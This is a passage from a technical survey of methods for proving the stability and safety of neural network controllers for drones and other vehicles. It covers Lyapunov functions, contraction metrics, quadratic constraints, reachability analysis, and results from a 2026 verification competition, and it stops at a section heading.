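A Taylor model covers a manoeuvre only up to the time or surface where the integration stops. To prove that a drone returns to hover from anywhere in a region, however long that takes, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that decreases along every trajectory. With it, they can prove convergence without computing any trajectories.

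### Lyapunov's conditions

Let the equilibrium be at x = 0, and let S be a closed and bounded region around it that no trajectory leaves. Every trajectory that starts in S converges to the equilibrium if there is a smooth function V with these properties:

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, N(x)) < 0 for every other x in S

The last line gives the rate at which V changes as the vehicle moves. This rate depends only on the current state, so the analyst can calculate it from the equation of motion and the network. Since V cannot fall below zero, the vehicle has to approach the only state at which V stops falling.

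For the one-neuron controller, take V = x²/2. Then

dV/dt = x(x − 2 tanh x)

which is negative exactly when x is not zero and |x| is less than 2 tanh|x|, that is, for tilts of up to about 1.915 in either direction. Larger tilts grow, so this interval is the entire region of attraction.

The eigenvalue test could not show this edge. The controller u = −0.2 tanh(10x) has the same slope at zero as the original, so it has the same eigenvalue of −1 and delay margin. But its command levels off at 0.2, so it recovers only from tilts below about 0.19.

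With several state variables, the choice of V matters much more. Engineers traditionally use a quadratic function, V = xᵀPx, whose matrix P they can compute from the linearised loop. The states where V is below a given value form an ellipsoid, which may fill only a small part of an irregular region of attraction.

The analyst must also choose a region that no trajectory leaves. Showing that V falls everywhere in a box around the target is not enough, because a drone flying outwards near the edge can cross into unchecked states even if braking is lowering V. Analysts therefore use a sublevel set, {x : V(x) < c}, that lies entirely inside the box. The drone cannot leave this set, because V would have to rise to c, and V falls everywhere in the box. The largest usable c is the lowest value of V on the edge of the box.

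### Finding a function for a neural controller

For a G&CNET, the value function from optimal control theory is a candidate for V. Under the optimal command, it falls at exactly the rate at which the vehicle incurs cost. In a minimum-time problem, it is the remaining flight time, which falls by one second every second. A network with nearly optimal commands should make it fall almost as fast. However, the value function of a realistic vehicle rarely has a formula, and it can have kinks where the optimal command jumps. In a minimum-fuel problem, it also stays constant while the engine is off, which violates the third condition.

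Ordinary training does not produce a Lyapunov function either. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the closed-loop guarantees that come with each family of methods, and its entry for reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics is "none intrinsic".

Many researchers therefore represent V by a second neural network and train it together with the controller. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, trace the method to a 2019 paper by Chang, Roohi and Gao. In their own version, the training program draws states from the region and adjusts both networks to reduce the average of

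max(0, ε‖x‖² − V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt + ε‖x‖²)

This penalty is zero at a state where V is positive and falling, both by a margin set by the small number ε. The program then looks for counterexamples, which are states that violate the conditions. For instance, it can start from random states and repeatedly move each one in the direction that increases the penalty. It adds any counterexamples to the training data. Once this search finds no more, a verifier checks the whole region. If the verifier cannot confirm the conditions in part of the region, the program takes new training states from that part and repeats the process.

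Training both networks from random weights often fails, because a random controller usually makes the vehicle unstable, and then no V can satisfy the conditions. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first train the controller to imitate a conventional linear one, then train V for that controller, and finally train the two together.

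They also choose the form of V so that some of the conditions hold automatically. One of their designs is

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

where G is a network that never shrinks the distance between two states to less than half. V is then zero at the equilibrium and at least ‖x‖²/8 elsewhere, whatever the weights, so the verifier only has to check that V falls. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a different structure, in which V is the sum of a quadratic function and a neural network.

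Requiring V to fall throughout a box can make the problem unsolvable, because the box may contain states from which no controller could recover. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reports this difficulty for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane: with that requirement, the search kept finding counterexamples. The remedy was to require a decrease only inside the sublevel set. For a controller that acts in discrete time steps, the condition becomes

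if V(x) < c, then V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x_next is in the box

where κ is a small positive number that sets the rate of convergence. Training can now shrink or reshape the sublevel set to avoid hopeless states. A set containing almost nothing would also satisfy the condition, so the penalty needs an extra term that rewards a large region.

The choice of training states affects how large that region becomes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use a theorem by Zubov that describes the region of attraction exactly. One function that satisfies it is

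W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt)

where a and p are positive constants and the integral runs over the whole future of a trajectory that starts at x. The integral is finite if the vehicle converges and infinite if it does not, so W is below 1 inside the region of attraction and equal to 1 outside. In the one-neuron example, W rises to 1 as the starting tilt approaches 1.915, because the vehicle takes longer and longer to return.

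Li, Zhong and colleagues train V to resemble W, and they draw training states from both sides of its estimated edge because random states may almost all fall on one side. For a cart balancing a pole, the region they found filled less than 1% of the training domain. They report regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods, though the largest ratios are partly due to how small some of the earlier regions were.

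### Checking the states between the samples

When training ends, the conditions hold at every state the search has tried, but this proves nothing about the states in between. Suppose training leaves a narrow spike in the one-neuron controller's command, a triangle 0.6 high and 0.002 wide centred on x = 1.005. An engineer who calculates dV/dt at every hundredth from 0.01 to 1.90 finds it negative at all 190 points. But the tilt grows near the tip of the spike, and a vehicle that starts at 1.5 gets stuck just above 1.005. Simulation would easily expose this fault, because every trajectory that starts above the spike has to enter it. With several state variables, most trajectories could go around it.

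Samples can support a proof if the analyst also knows how fast dV/dt can change between them, but the samples have to be closely spaced. With 100 values per state variable, two variables require 10,000 samples and ten require 10²⁰.

Verifiers avoid this problem by working with whole boxes of states. One kind is a satisfiability solver, such as dReal, which Hu and colleagues use. The solver checks whether any state in the region violates the conditions. If it shows that none exists, that proves the conditions hold throughout the region. It does this with interval arithmetic, which calculates a range containing every value an expression can take on a box.

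To prove that the one-neuron controller reduces every tilt between 0.5 and 1.5, for instance, the solver bounds x − 2 tanh x. On this interval tanh x lies between 0.462 and 0.905, so

0.5 − 2(0.905) ≤ x − 2 tanh x ≤ 1.5 − 2(0.462)

The upper bound is about 0.58, which is positive, so the check is inconclusive and the solver splits the interval in half. The upper bound is about −0.02 between 1 and 1.5, which proves that half. It is about 0.08 between 0.5 and 1, so the solver splits that half again, and both quarters pass.

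The bound on the full interval was loose because it combined the largest x with the smallest tanh x, which never occur together. Linear bound propagation keeps track of some of this dependence. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network, layer by layer. Between 0.5 and 1.5, tanh x lies above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. This gives

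x − 2 tanh x ≤ 0.114x − 0.481 ≤ −0.31

which proves the claim in one step. For larger problems, verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting. Li, Zhong and colleagues extended a verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN, to the derivatives that appear in dV/dt, and it was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they could verify. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also uses bounds on the function's curvature. Each box takes longer to check, but the tighter bounds greatly reduce the number of boxes.

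Another option for ReLU networks uses the fact that many neurons are always on or always off inside a box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli identify these neurons with interval bounds, then use an optimisation program to search the possible settings of the rest for the largest increase in V.

A check can fail on a stable vehicle if the bounds are too loose. Splitting the region further may fix this, but it takes more computing time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, reduce this time by training directly on the bounds. They divide the region into boxes, calculate an upper bound on the violation in each one, and adjust the networks to lower these bounds. After each pass through the data, the program splits the boxes that still fail.

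On the planar quadrotor, this cut the verification time from 1.1 hours with the 2024 method to 49 seconds. The verified region had 16 times the volume, which in six dimensions means it extended only about 59% farther in each direction. In a harder version of the problem, where the controller has to estimate the quadrotor's state from lidar readings, the verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region's volume grew by a factor of 164.

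### The gap around the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V and dV/dt are both zero. The upper bound on dV/dt over any box containing this point is therefore at least zero, so a check that dV/dt is strictly negative cannot succeed, however small the box is. The usual solution is to exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the check.

The proof then shows only that the vehicle reaches the neighbourhood. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that this "does not establish asymptotic stability of the origin". Li, Zhong and colleagues leave out a small sublevel set of V. This is better than leaving out an arbitrary ball because V falls at the edge of the set, so a vehicle that enters cannot leave. For a drone that only has to stay within a centimetre of its target, such a result may be enough.

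The eigenvalue test does not necessarily fill the gap, because the excluded neighbourhood may be larger than the deviations it covers. What the analyst needs is a local proof with an explicit radius. For the one-neuron controller and positive x, tanh x is greater than x − x³/3, so

x − 2 tanh x < −x + 2x³/3

The right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1.22. This range covers the gap and overlaps the interval check that began at 0.5.

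Hu and colleagues apply the same idea to their networks. Near the equilibrium they use a quadratic function V_loc = xᵀPx, which satisfies

dV_loc/dt ≤ −(q − K‖x‖)‖x‖²

Here q measures how fast the linearised loop makes V_loc fall, and K measures how strongly the real loop curves away from the linear one. V_loc therefore falls wherever ‖x‖ is less than q/K. In the paper's three examples, the excluded ball had a radius of 0.04 to 0.1, in units where the region extends to 1 in each direction. The local proof could cover a larger radius in every case.

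The weak point is the value of K, which Hu and colleagues set to the largest curvature they find at densely sampled states. The last step of the proof therefore depends on sampling. They also sample only inside the excluded ball, although a trajectory may briefly leave the ball before it converges. Both problems look fixable, since interval methods could bound the curvature over a slightly larger ball.

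### Systems identified from data

The main aim of Hu and colleagues is to control a system whose equations are not fully known. They assume that its motion is a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients:

dx/dt = A Z(x, u)

Z is a list of candidate terms, such as x₁, sin x₁ and x₁x₂, and the matrix A holds their coefficients. The engineer records the state, the command and the rate of change of the state at many moments, then solves for A by least squares. If the measurements are exact and the list includes every term that matters, the result is exact. Training and verification then proceed as for any other model.

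Their first example is the Lorenz system, a set of three equations known for chaotic motion. From 300 samples, they identified the equations and trained a controller that brings the system to rest at the origin. The verifier confirmed the conditions on a cube extending 1 unit from the origin in each direction, apart from the excluded ball. Without control, the system circles around two points almost 30 units from the origin, so the cube covers a very small part of its usual range.

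The second example, an iron ball suspended below an electromagnet, also has three state variables. Fifty samples were enough to identify the equations, and the region covers air gaps within 1.5 mm of the intended 7 mm. The third example is a pendulum balanced upright, and its region covers angles of up to 3.14 radians and speeds of up to 2 radians per second. The pendulum measurements contained bounded errors, and the proof covers every model consistent with them. In all three cases, convergence is guaranteed only from a sublevel set inside the region. Hu and colleagues give no computing times.

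For an aircraft, the hardest part would probably be listing the candidate terms. A pendulum's equation contains a few familiar functions, but nobody knows exactly which functions describe the airflow around a drone close to the ground.

### Contraction: convergence to a moving target

A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one equilibrium. A drone that has to follow many different flight paths would need a separate proof for each of them. Contraction is a stronger property that covers them together. It means that any two trajectories approach each other:

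d(x(t), y(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) d(x(0), y(0))

where d is a distance and c is a positive rate. If one of the trajectories is the planned path, a vehicle that starts slightly off the path converges to it. The path does not have to end at an equilibrium.

Contraction can fail even where every trajectory converges to the same point. In the one-neuron example, a small gap between two tilts shrinks only where the slope of the closed loop, 1 − 2/cosh²x, is negative, which is true for tilts below about 0.88. Two vehicles that start at 1.7 and 1.8 both return to zero, but the gap between them grows about fourfold before it starts to shrink.

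Measuring distance differently can solve this problem. A contraction metric M(x) gives the same gap more weight at some states than at others. If a gap at a tilt of 1.8 counts for much more than the same gap at 0.9, the weighted distance can shrink while the vehicles move apart. With several state variables, M(x) is a matrix, and the region is contracting if the matrix

M J + JᵀM + dM/dt + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue at any state in it. J is the matrix of slopes of the closed loop, ∂f/∂x with the network included.

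Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and a metric together for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity, and one each for thrust, roll, pitch and yaw. Linear bound propagation gives a range for each of the 100 entries of a 10 × 10 matrix whose symmetric part is half the matrix above. The program then has to show that no matrix within these ranges violates the condition. Trying every combination of extreme entries would mean 2¹⁰⁰ checks, which is more than 10³⁰. A theorem by Rohn reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The matrices to check are

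G_c + diag(s) G_Δ diag(s)

where G_c holds the midpoints of the ranges, G_Δ holds half their widths, and s runs through every list of ten signs, each +1 or −1. A graphics processor can do these checks in parallel.

How the condition is written in the program also matters, because interval methods treat repeated appearances of a variable as independent. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a small example in which the upper bound is 1.5 for the usual form of the condition and 0 for a rearranged form of the same expression. Only the rearranged form proves contraction, and they used it for the quadrotor.

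They began with a region one hundredth of the intended size and enlarged it whenever the current region passed verification. The final region extends 10 m from the centre along each position axis and covers velocities of up to 5 m/s along each axis. It also covers thrusts between two-thirds and four-thirds of the quadrotor's weight, roll and pitch of up to 22.5 degrees, and yaw of up to 90 degrees. The program divided this region into 100 pieces by roll and pitch and ran 1,024 checks on each. Training and verification took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including 62 seconds to compile the program.

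To follow a planned path x_d(t) with planned commands u_d(t), the quadrotor uses

u = N(x) − N(x_d) + u_d

This requires only two evaluations of the network at each moment. The controller relies on a planned path, so it replaces a conventional tracking controller and is not a G&CNET.

Harapanahalli and colleagues proved that the contraction condition holds at every state in the region, but they did not prove that the region is a region of attraction, because a quadrotor that starts there may leave it. The guarantee applies to a vehicle that starts inside a tube around the planned path, and the whole tube has to fit inside the region. By their simplest estimate of the tube, if every state within a distance R of the path lies in the region, the guarantee covers starting errors of up to R/√50, or about 0.14R. This distance combines all ten state variables, including roll and pitch, which cannot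 exceed 0.39 radians, so R cannot exceed 0.39. The guaranteed starting error is therefore at most about 0.056, which is 5.6 cm if only one position coordinate is wrong. The true tube may be much wider, but finding it would require a difficult search for shortest paths in the metric.

The simulated quadrotor performed far better than this. Harapanahalli and colleagues started it from 100 random states across the region and had it follow a knot-shaped path. Some trajectories left the region, but the controller brought them back to the path. The proof puts no limits on the commands, but a real quadrotor cannot change its thrust and attitude arbitrarily fast. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave command limits and a proof that the vehicle stays in the region for future work.

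### How large the verified regions are

The results are hard to compare, because the researchers studied different systems and measured different things.

| Source | System | State variables | Verified region | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum balanced upright | 2 | Region of attraction with an average area of 821, in radians × radians per second | 259 s for training and verification |
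| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Car following a circular path | 2 | Region of attraction with an average area of 56, in metres × radians | 73 s for training and verification |
| Hu and colleagues | Lorenz system | 3 | Decrease of V on a cube with sides of 2, minus a ball of radius 0.1 | Not reported |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Region of attraction with 16 times the volume of the 2024 result | 49 s for verification |
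| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor in three dimensions | 10 | Contraction condition on a box 20 m wide in position | 644 s for training and verification |

Ledesma Martin and Pauli obtained their large regions partly by expanding them after training. Once the verifier has confirmed a square of states, it checks successively larger rings around the square until one fails. For the pendulum, this raised the average area from 132 to 821 without retraining.

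The pendulum is a fairly easy test because its motor can deliver 6 N·m, about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the controller never has to swing it back and forth to gain energy. The proof also applies only to a model that advances in steps of 0.05 s and treats the speed as constant during each step. The expanded squares reached speeds of about 28 radians per second, at which the pendulum turns by 80 degrees in one step. The model is crude at such speeds, so results for the outer part of the region may have little bearing on a real pendulum.

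Neural Lyapunov functions did not always certify larger regions than quadratic ones. For the pendulum, the best neural design certified an average area about 2.5 times as large as a quadratic function did. For the car, the quadratic function certified 2.3 times as much area as the neural design and took less than half the time. It therefore makes sense to try a quadratic function before training a network to represent V.

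The number of state variables limits these proofs more than the size of the network does. By its published dimensions, the controller of Harapanahalli and colleagues has about 2,900 parameters, slightly more than the G&CNETs of Holt and colleagues. But a verifier that has to divide every state variable into ten parts needs 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six and 10¹⁶ for the 16 variables of a racing drone. Splitting only where the bounds are loose, or splitting only some of the variables, helps a great deal. For contraction, each added state variable also doubles the number of corner checks, so 16 variables would need 65,536 for each piece.

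Progress has been slow. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) reported verified Lyapunov conditions for a planar quadrotor with six state variables, in a box that reached 0.75 m from the target and 90 degrees of pitch. Five years later, researchers can verify systems of that size much faster and over larger regions. However, the only system in the table with more than six state variables has a proof of contraction but no proven region of attraction.

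Certified regions also tend to be smaller than the regions from which vehicles recover in simulation. A sublevel set has to fit inside the box that the verifier checked, and its shape may not match the box. For the pendulum, the certified region covered only about a quarter of the squares on which V falls. Hu and colleagues found that V also falls at states well outside the sublevel set they could use. An engineer who keeps the vehicle inside the certified region therefore gives up many states from which it would probably recover.

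Most of these methods train a new controller along with its proof, which is awkward for a team that already has a near-optimal G&CNET. The team could retrain it with a Lyapunov penalty, but this might make its trajectories less optimal. It could also keep the network fixed and train only V. If that search fails, the team still won't know whether the controller is unstable somewhere or the search missed a valid V.

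## Allowing for errors in the vehicle model

A Lyapunov proof applies to the equations the analyst wrote down, and no vehicle matches them exactly. The proof for the one-neuron controller covers every tilt below 1.915. But if the motor delivers 15% less than the controller commands, the closed loop becomes dx/dt = x − 1.7 tanh(x), and a vehicle that starts at a tilt of 1.7 tips over. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much model error it can tolerate, so on its own it is weak evidence about a real vehicle.

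Schoellig and colleagues explain that an analyst who knows the dynamics only approximately has to include the model error in the analysis, either as a disturbance of limited size or as a probability distribution. Two main tools handle disturbances of limited size. Quadratic constraints test stability for a whole family of models at once. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the vehicle can enter under any disturbance within the limit.

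### Replacing each neuron by a pair of lines

Linear control theory can handle everything in a network except its activation functions. Quadratic constraints replace each activation function by a simple description of where its curve can lie. As long as |x| ≤ a, the curve tanh(x) lies between two straight lines through the origin, one with slope 1 and one with slope α:

(tanh(x) − αx)(x − tanh(x)) ≥ 0 for |x| ≤ a, with α = tanh(a)/a

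This is the sector condition. For a = 1.5, the lower slope α is about 0.60. The analyst then replaces the neuron's exact curve with an unknown gain between α and 1 that may change over time. This turns the network into a linear system with bounded uncertainty.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, do this for every neuron at once. Let z be the list of all inputs to the activation functions and w the list of their outputs, with every quantity measured from its value at the equilibrium. For a linear vehicle, the closed loop is

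dx/dt = Ax + Bw, z = Cx + Dw

where the matrices contain the vehicle's equations and the network's weights. The analyst looks for a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx and non-negative weights λᵢ such that, whenever x and w are not both zero,

2xᵀP(Ax + Bw) + 2 Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢzᵢ)(zᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

The first term is dV/dt. The sum is never negative for outputs that the network can produce, so dV/dt must be negative. Collecting the terms gives a linear matrix inequality:

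M(P) + S(λ) ≺ 0, with M(P) = [AᵀP + PA, PB; BᵀP, 0]

The semicolon starts a new row of the matrix, S(λ) contains the sector terms, and ≺ 0 means every eigenvalue is negative. P and λ enter linearly, so standard software can find a solution or report that none exists. Yin and colleagues use the equivalent condition for a controller that acts in discrete time steps.

For the one-neuron controller with a = 1.5, choosing P = 0.3 and λ = 1 gives the matrix

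[−0.61, 1.00; 1.00, −2.00]

whose eigenvalues are about −0.08 and −2.5. Every tilt up to 1.5 therefore dies out. A solution exists whenever α is greater than 1/2, which holds for every a below 1.915, so in this example the method loses nothing. It also extends to the weak motor. If the motor delivers anything between 85% and 100% of the command, the condition becomes 1.7α > 1, and the proof covers tilts up to about 1.55. It holds even if the motor's strength varies during the flight.

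In a deeper network, the analyst chooses limits for the inputs of the first layer and uses them to calculate the range of inputs to later layers. A further inequality keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside those limits, so that the sector conditions stay valid along every trajectory. Wider limits allow a larger ellipsoid but push the two lines further apart, and if the limits are too wide, the inequality has no solution.

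### Covering unknown parts of the vehicle

Sectors can also enclose parts of the vehicle model. Yin and colleagues analysed a simulated pendulum balanced upright by a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The torque from gravity depends on sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright. Because sin θ is not linear, they wrote it as θ minus a remainder, which lies between 0 and 0.087θ for angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees). They also enclosed the motor's torque limit in a sector.

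Delays and unmodelled motor dynamics have memory, so a condition on each separate moment cannot describe them well. An integral quadratic constraint applies to a signal accumulated over time. For example,

∫ (r²v² − q²) dt ≥ 0

means that an unknown component never puts out more than r² times the energy v that went in, where q is its output. In their second example, Yin and colleagues used such constraints for a car travelling at 28 m/s whose steering could differ from the command by up to 10%, with any linear dynamics. One proof covers all of these steering systems.

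They then added a constraint on the slopes of the activation functions that links one time step to the next. This raised the determinant used to measure the size of the certified ellipsoid from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The paper calls the determinant proportional to volume, but volume is proportional to its square root, so the volume grew by about 85%. The constraint required one additional state variable per neuron, which added 64 to the car model's original four.

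Aviation engineers already use a similar idea. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, note that FAA regulations include gain and phase margins, which limit how far the strength or the timing of the loop can change before it becomes unstable. A loop with large margins of both kinds can still fail if both change slightly at once. The disk margin covers joint changes by multiplying the command by

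(1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), with |δ| < r

where δ is a complex number, so that it can shift timing as well as strength. Junnarkar and colleagues derive a matrix inequality that certifies such a margin for a network controller. Near zero tilt, the one-neuron loop has r = 2/3. It tolerates any gain between half and double, or a phase lag of up to 37 degrees, along with the combinations inside the disk. For a phase lag alone the limit is 60 degrees.

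A proof can also cover a family of networks. *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (2024) adds a network to a linear controller and gives a condition for stability under variations in the vehicle's parameters. The condition applies to every network whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple, L, of the change in its input. A team could retrain the network without repeating the proof, as long as the new version stays within the same bound.

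### Why the test can reject a good controller

The sector condition treats neurons as independent, and in most networks they are not. The one-neuron command could equally come from two neurons:

u = −4 tanh(x) + 2 tanh(x)

The vehicle would fly exactly as before, but the tilt the test can certify falls from 1.915 to about 1.03, because the test has to allow for the first neuron responding weakly while the second responds strongly. A trained network may contain many neurons that partly cancel in this way.

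A failed test is therefore hard to interpret. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (Shah and Cortés, 2025) mentions a recent result for linear vehicles. If the test's inequality has no solution, some nonlinearity permitted by the constraints destabilises the loop, but it need not be the network under test.

The other difficulty is the size of the matrix. It has a row for every neuron, and the computation needed to solve the inequality rises steeply with the number of rows. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls this computation prohibitive for high-capacity networks. A related method describes the activation functions with polynomial inequalities. According to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), this method has handled controllers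 with up to several hundred neurons, although it can only approximate curves such as tanh. The G&CNETs of Holt and colleagues have 96 hidden neurons, which is within this range.

An analyst can summarise a larger network by a single number, the most its output can change per unit change in input. This takes little computation but discards much of the information about the network. The number is 2 for the one-neuron controller and also for u = +2 tanh(x), which pushes the vehicle over, so no test based on this number alone can tell the two apart.

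*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. The matrices in its test grow only with the widths of the last two layers, so adding layers does not enlarge them, and the test keeps some of the information about how the network and vehicle interact. Like contraction, the test compares pairs of trajectories, so it does not need a known equilibrium.

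However, their constraint lets every neuron's slope lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Setting every slope to 0 amounts to disconnecting the network, so the inequality can hold only if the rest of the loop is stable without the network. The one-neuron vehicle and the quadcopter of 2018 both fail this condition. The method could work for a network that refines the commands of a conventional stabilising controller. The local sectors of Yin and colleagues are more suitable for a G&CNET that must do all the stabilising.

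### When the state multiplies the command

Most of this work assumes a linear vehicle, but a drone is not linear even for small tilts. Its sideways acceleration is roughly thrust times tilt divided by mass, which multiplies a command by a state. Systems with such products are called bilinear. Shah and Cortés treat the state in each product as an unknown number inside a chosen region, so that the product becomes a bounded uncertainty like the neurons. They consider systems of the form

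z_next = A₀z + B₀u + D(z ⊗ u) + φ(u) + Ψ(u)z

where z is the state and z ⊗ u lists every product of a state variable and a command. The networks φ and Ψ represent part of the vehicle's dynamics. The controller is not a trained network: solving a matrix inequality produces it, along with an ellipsoid from which the system converges.

The paper's example has four state variables, two commands and two networks, each with two hidden layers of ten neurons. The paper gives the region as a ball of radius 0.08, but the reported ellipsoid is too large to fit in it. The trace of the ellipsoid's matrix is 0.196, while the maximum for an ellipsoid inside that ball is 0.026. The numbers would be consistent if 0.08 were the limit on the squared distance, making the radius about 0.28. The proof also assumes that the networks represent the real system exactly, so applying the result to that system would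 require a separate bound on the networks' error.

For bilinear systems without a network, *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) gives the size of the matrix problem as roughly (n + m + nm)² for n state variables and m commands. That is about 290 for the 2018 quadcopter, with five state variables and two commands, and about 7,000 for a racing drone with 16 state variables and four motors. The problem grows far more slowly than the number of boxes needed to divide up a 16-dimensional space. For a drone, the additional rows for the neurons and the looseness of the bounds are more likely to be the obstacles.

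### Following every possible trajectory

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states instead of a candidate for V. Most controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold their command in between. For each interval, the program

- computes a set that contains every command the network can give for the current set of states,
- integrates the vehicle's equations for all of those states, commands and permitted disturbances, and
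- uses the resulting set as the start of the next interval.

If the reachable sets contain no forbidden state, no trajectory enters one during the period the calculation covers. The exact sets have complicated shapes, so the program encloses them in simpler ones that are slightly too large. The starting set for the next interval then includes some states the vehicle cannot reach, and this excess can grow from one interval to the next.

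Suppose that the one-neuron controller updates its command every 0.1 time units, so that

x_next = 1.105x + 0.105u, with u = −2 tanh(x)

and that the tilt starts between −0.05 and 0.05. A program that encloses x and u separately has to allow for a tilt of 0.05 together with a command of +0.10, although the controller always pushes the other way. After ten updates this program reports tilts of up to 0.75, when the true limit has shrunk to 0.016. After 15 updates the reported set extends past 1.915, and the program can no longer rule out a crash.

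Better programs track how the command depends on the state. Here the command equals −2x with an error of at most 0.0001, so substituting it gives 0.895x plus a negligible remainder. The computed set then shrinks almost as fast as the real one. Over a wider set the error is larger, because tanh bends away from the line. As with Taylor models, splitting the set reduces the error but increases the number of pieces. Halving the width of a piece cuts the error of a linear enclosure of a smooth curve to about a quarter.

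### A gust of at most 0.3

An analyst can work out the sets by hand when there is only one state variable. An example is the earlier one-neuron loop with a gust w(t), now with |w(t)| ≤ 0.3.

At a positive tilt x, the controller pulls the vehicle back at the rate 2 tanh(x) − x. This rate equals 0.3 at tilts of about 0.32 and 1.52 and exceeds it in between. A vehicle that starts within about 1.52 of zero therefore moves inwards, whatever the gust does, until it settles within about 0.32 of zero. The gust can still move the vehicle within that band but cannot push it out.

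Stronger gusts narrow the gap between the two limits. With a disturbance of up to 0.5, the vehicle must start at a tilt within about 1.10 and settles only within 0.67. The pull toward upright peaks at about 0.53, at a tilt of 0.88. If the disturbance can exceed 0.53, no safe interval remains, because a steady push that strong tips the vehicle over even from zero tilt.

The disturbance can represent a model error as well as wind. A motor that is up to 15% weak changes the tilt rate by at most 0.3, so this calculation covers it. But the calculation proves only that the vehicle settles within 0.32, whereas the sector calculation for the same motor proved convergence to zero. The sector calculation gives a stronger result because it uses the fact that a weak motor causes no error when the command is zero. An analyst who knows the source of an error should therefore describe it as precisely as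 possible.

### The verification competition of 2026

Developers of reachability tools compare them every year on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table gives the results for the aerospace benchmarks. "Unsafe" means the tool found a trajectory that breaks the requirement, which is as useful to an engineer as a proof.

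| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, 12 state variables | Unsafe, 7 s | Unsafe, 6 s | Unsafe, 2 s | No result |
| Attitude of a rigid body, 6 | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 7 s | Contradictory report |
| Quadrotor, 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided | No result |
| Spacecraft docking, 4 | Undecided | No result | Undecided | No result |
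| Collision avoidance, average pilot | 2 of 4 cases proved, 2 unsafe | 2 proved, 2 unsafe | 2 proved, 2 unsafe | No result |
| Collision avoidance, worst pilot | 1 of 4 cases proved, 3 unsafe | 1 proved, 3 unsafe | No result | No result |

The quadrotor result is the most encouraging for flight control. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons had to bring the drone to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m and hold it there, within a five-second horizon. The drone could start up to 0.4 m from its nominal position and move at up to 0.4 m/s along each axis. CROWN-Reach succeeded by dividing these starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the developers made every range 100 times smaller. Even the result for the full ranges is fairly narrow, because the drone always starts level and without rotation, and its mass is known exactly.

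No tool solved the docking problem, in which the spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. The simulated trajectories looked stable, but CORA's computed sets grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The small margin may also contribute, since the maximum starting speed at the closest position is 0.396 m/s and the limit there is 0.403 m/s. When the starting speed was halved, JuliaReach proved the requirement in seven seconds.

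For the attitude problem, immrax's results table lists the requirement as violated, but the accompanying text describes it as verified. immrax also assumes that the network updates its command continuously. On a simple pendulum, the other three tools proved the requirement for a controller that updates every 0.05 s, but immrax found a violation with continuous updates, so a proof for one timing model does not carry over to another.

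Frequent updates also make the analysis harder, because every update adds some excess. Balancing a pole on a cart for ten seconds, with an update every 0.02 s, takes 500 updates. Only CORA proved the requirement for this task, after cutting each starting range to 40% of its length. The way a network is trained can greatly affect the analysis time. In a navigation task, CORA needed 412 s for an ordinary network and 2.3 s for one trained on sets of states.

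The competition provides limited evidence about model errors, because only two of the 12 benchmarks contain any uncertainty beyond the starting state. One is a simple car with a disturbance of at most 0.0001, which JuliaReach treated as an unknown constant. The other is collision avoidance, where the pilot's response varies. The networks also remain small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the list of solved problems hardly changed from 2025. Some tools can include larger disturbances, but these results do not show how large an error they could tolerate on a 12-variable aircraft.

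### What the collision-avoidance proofs left open

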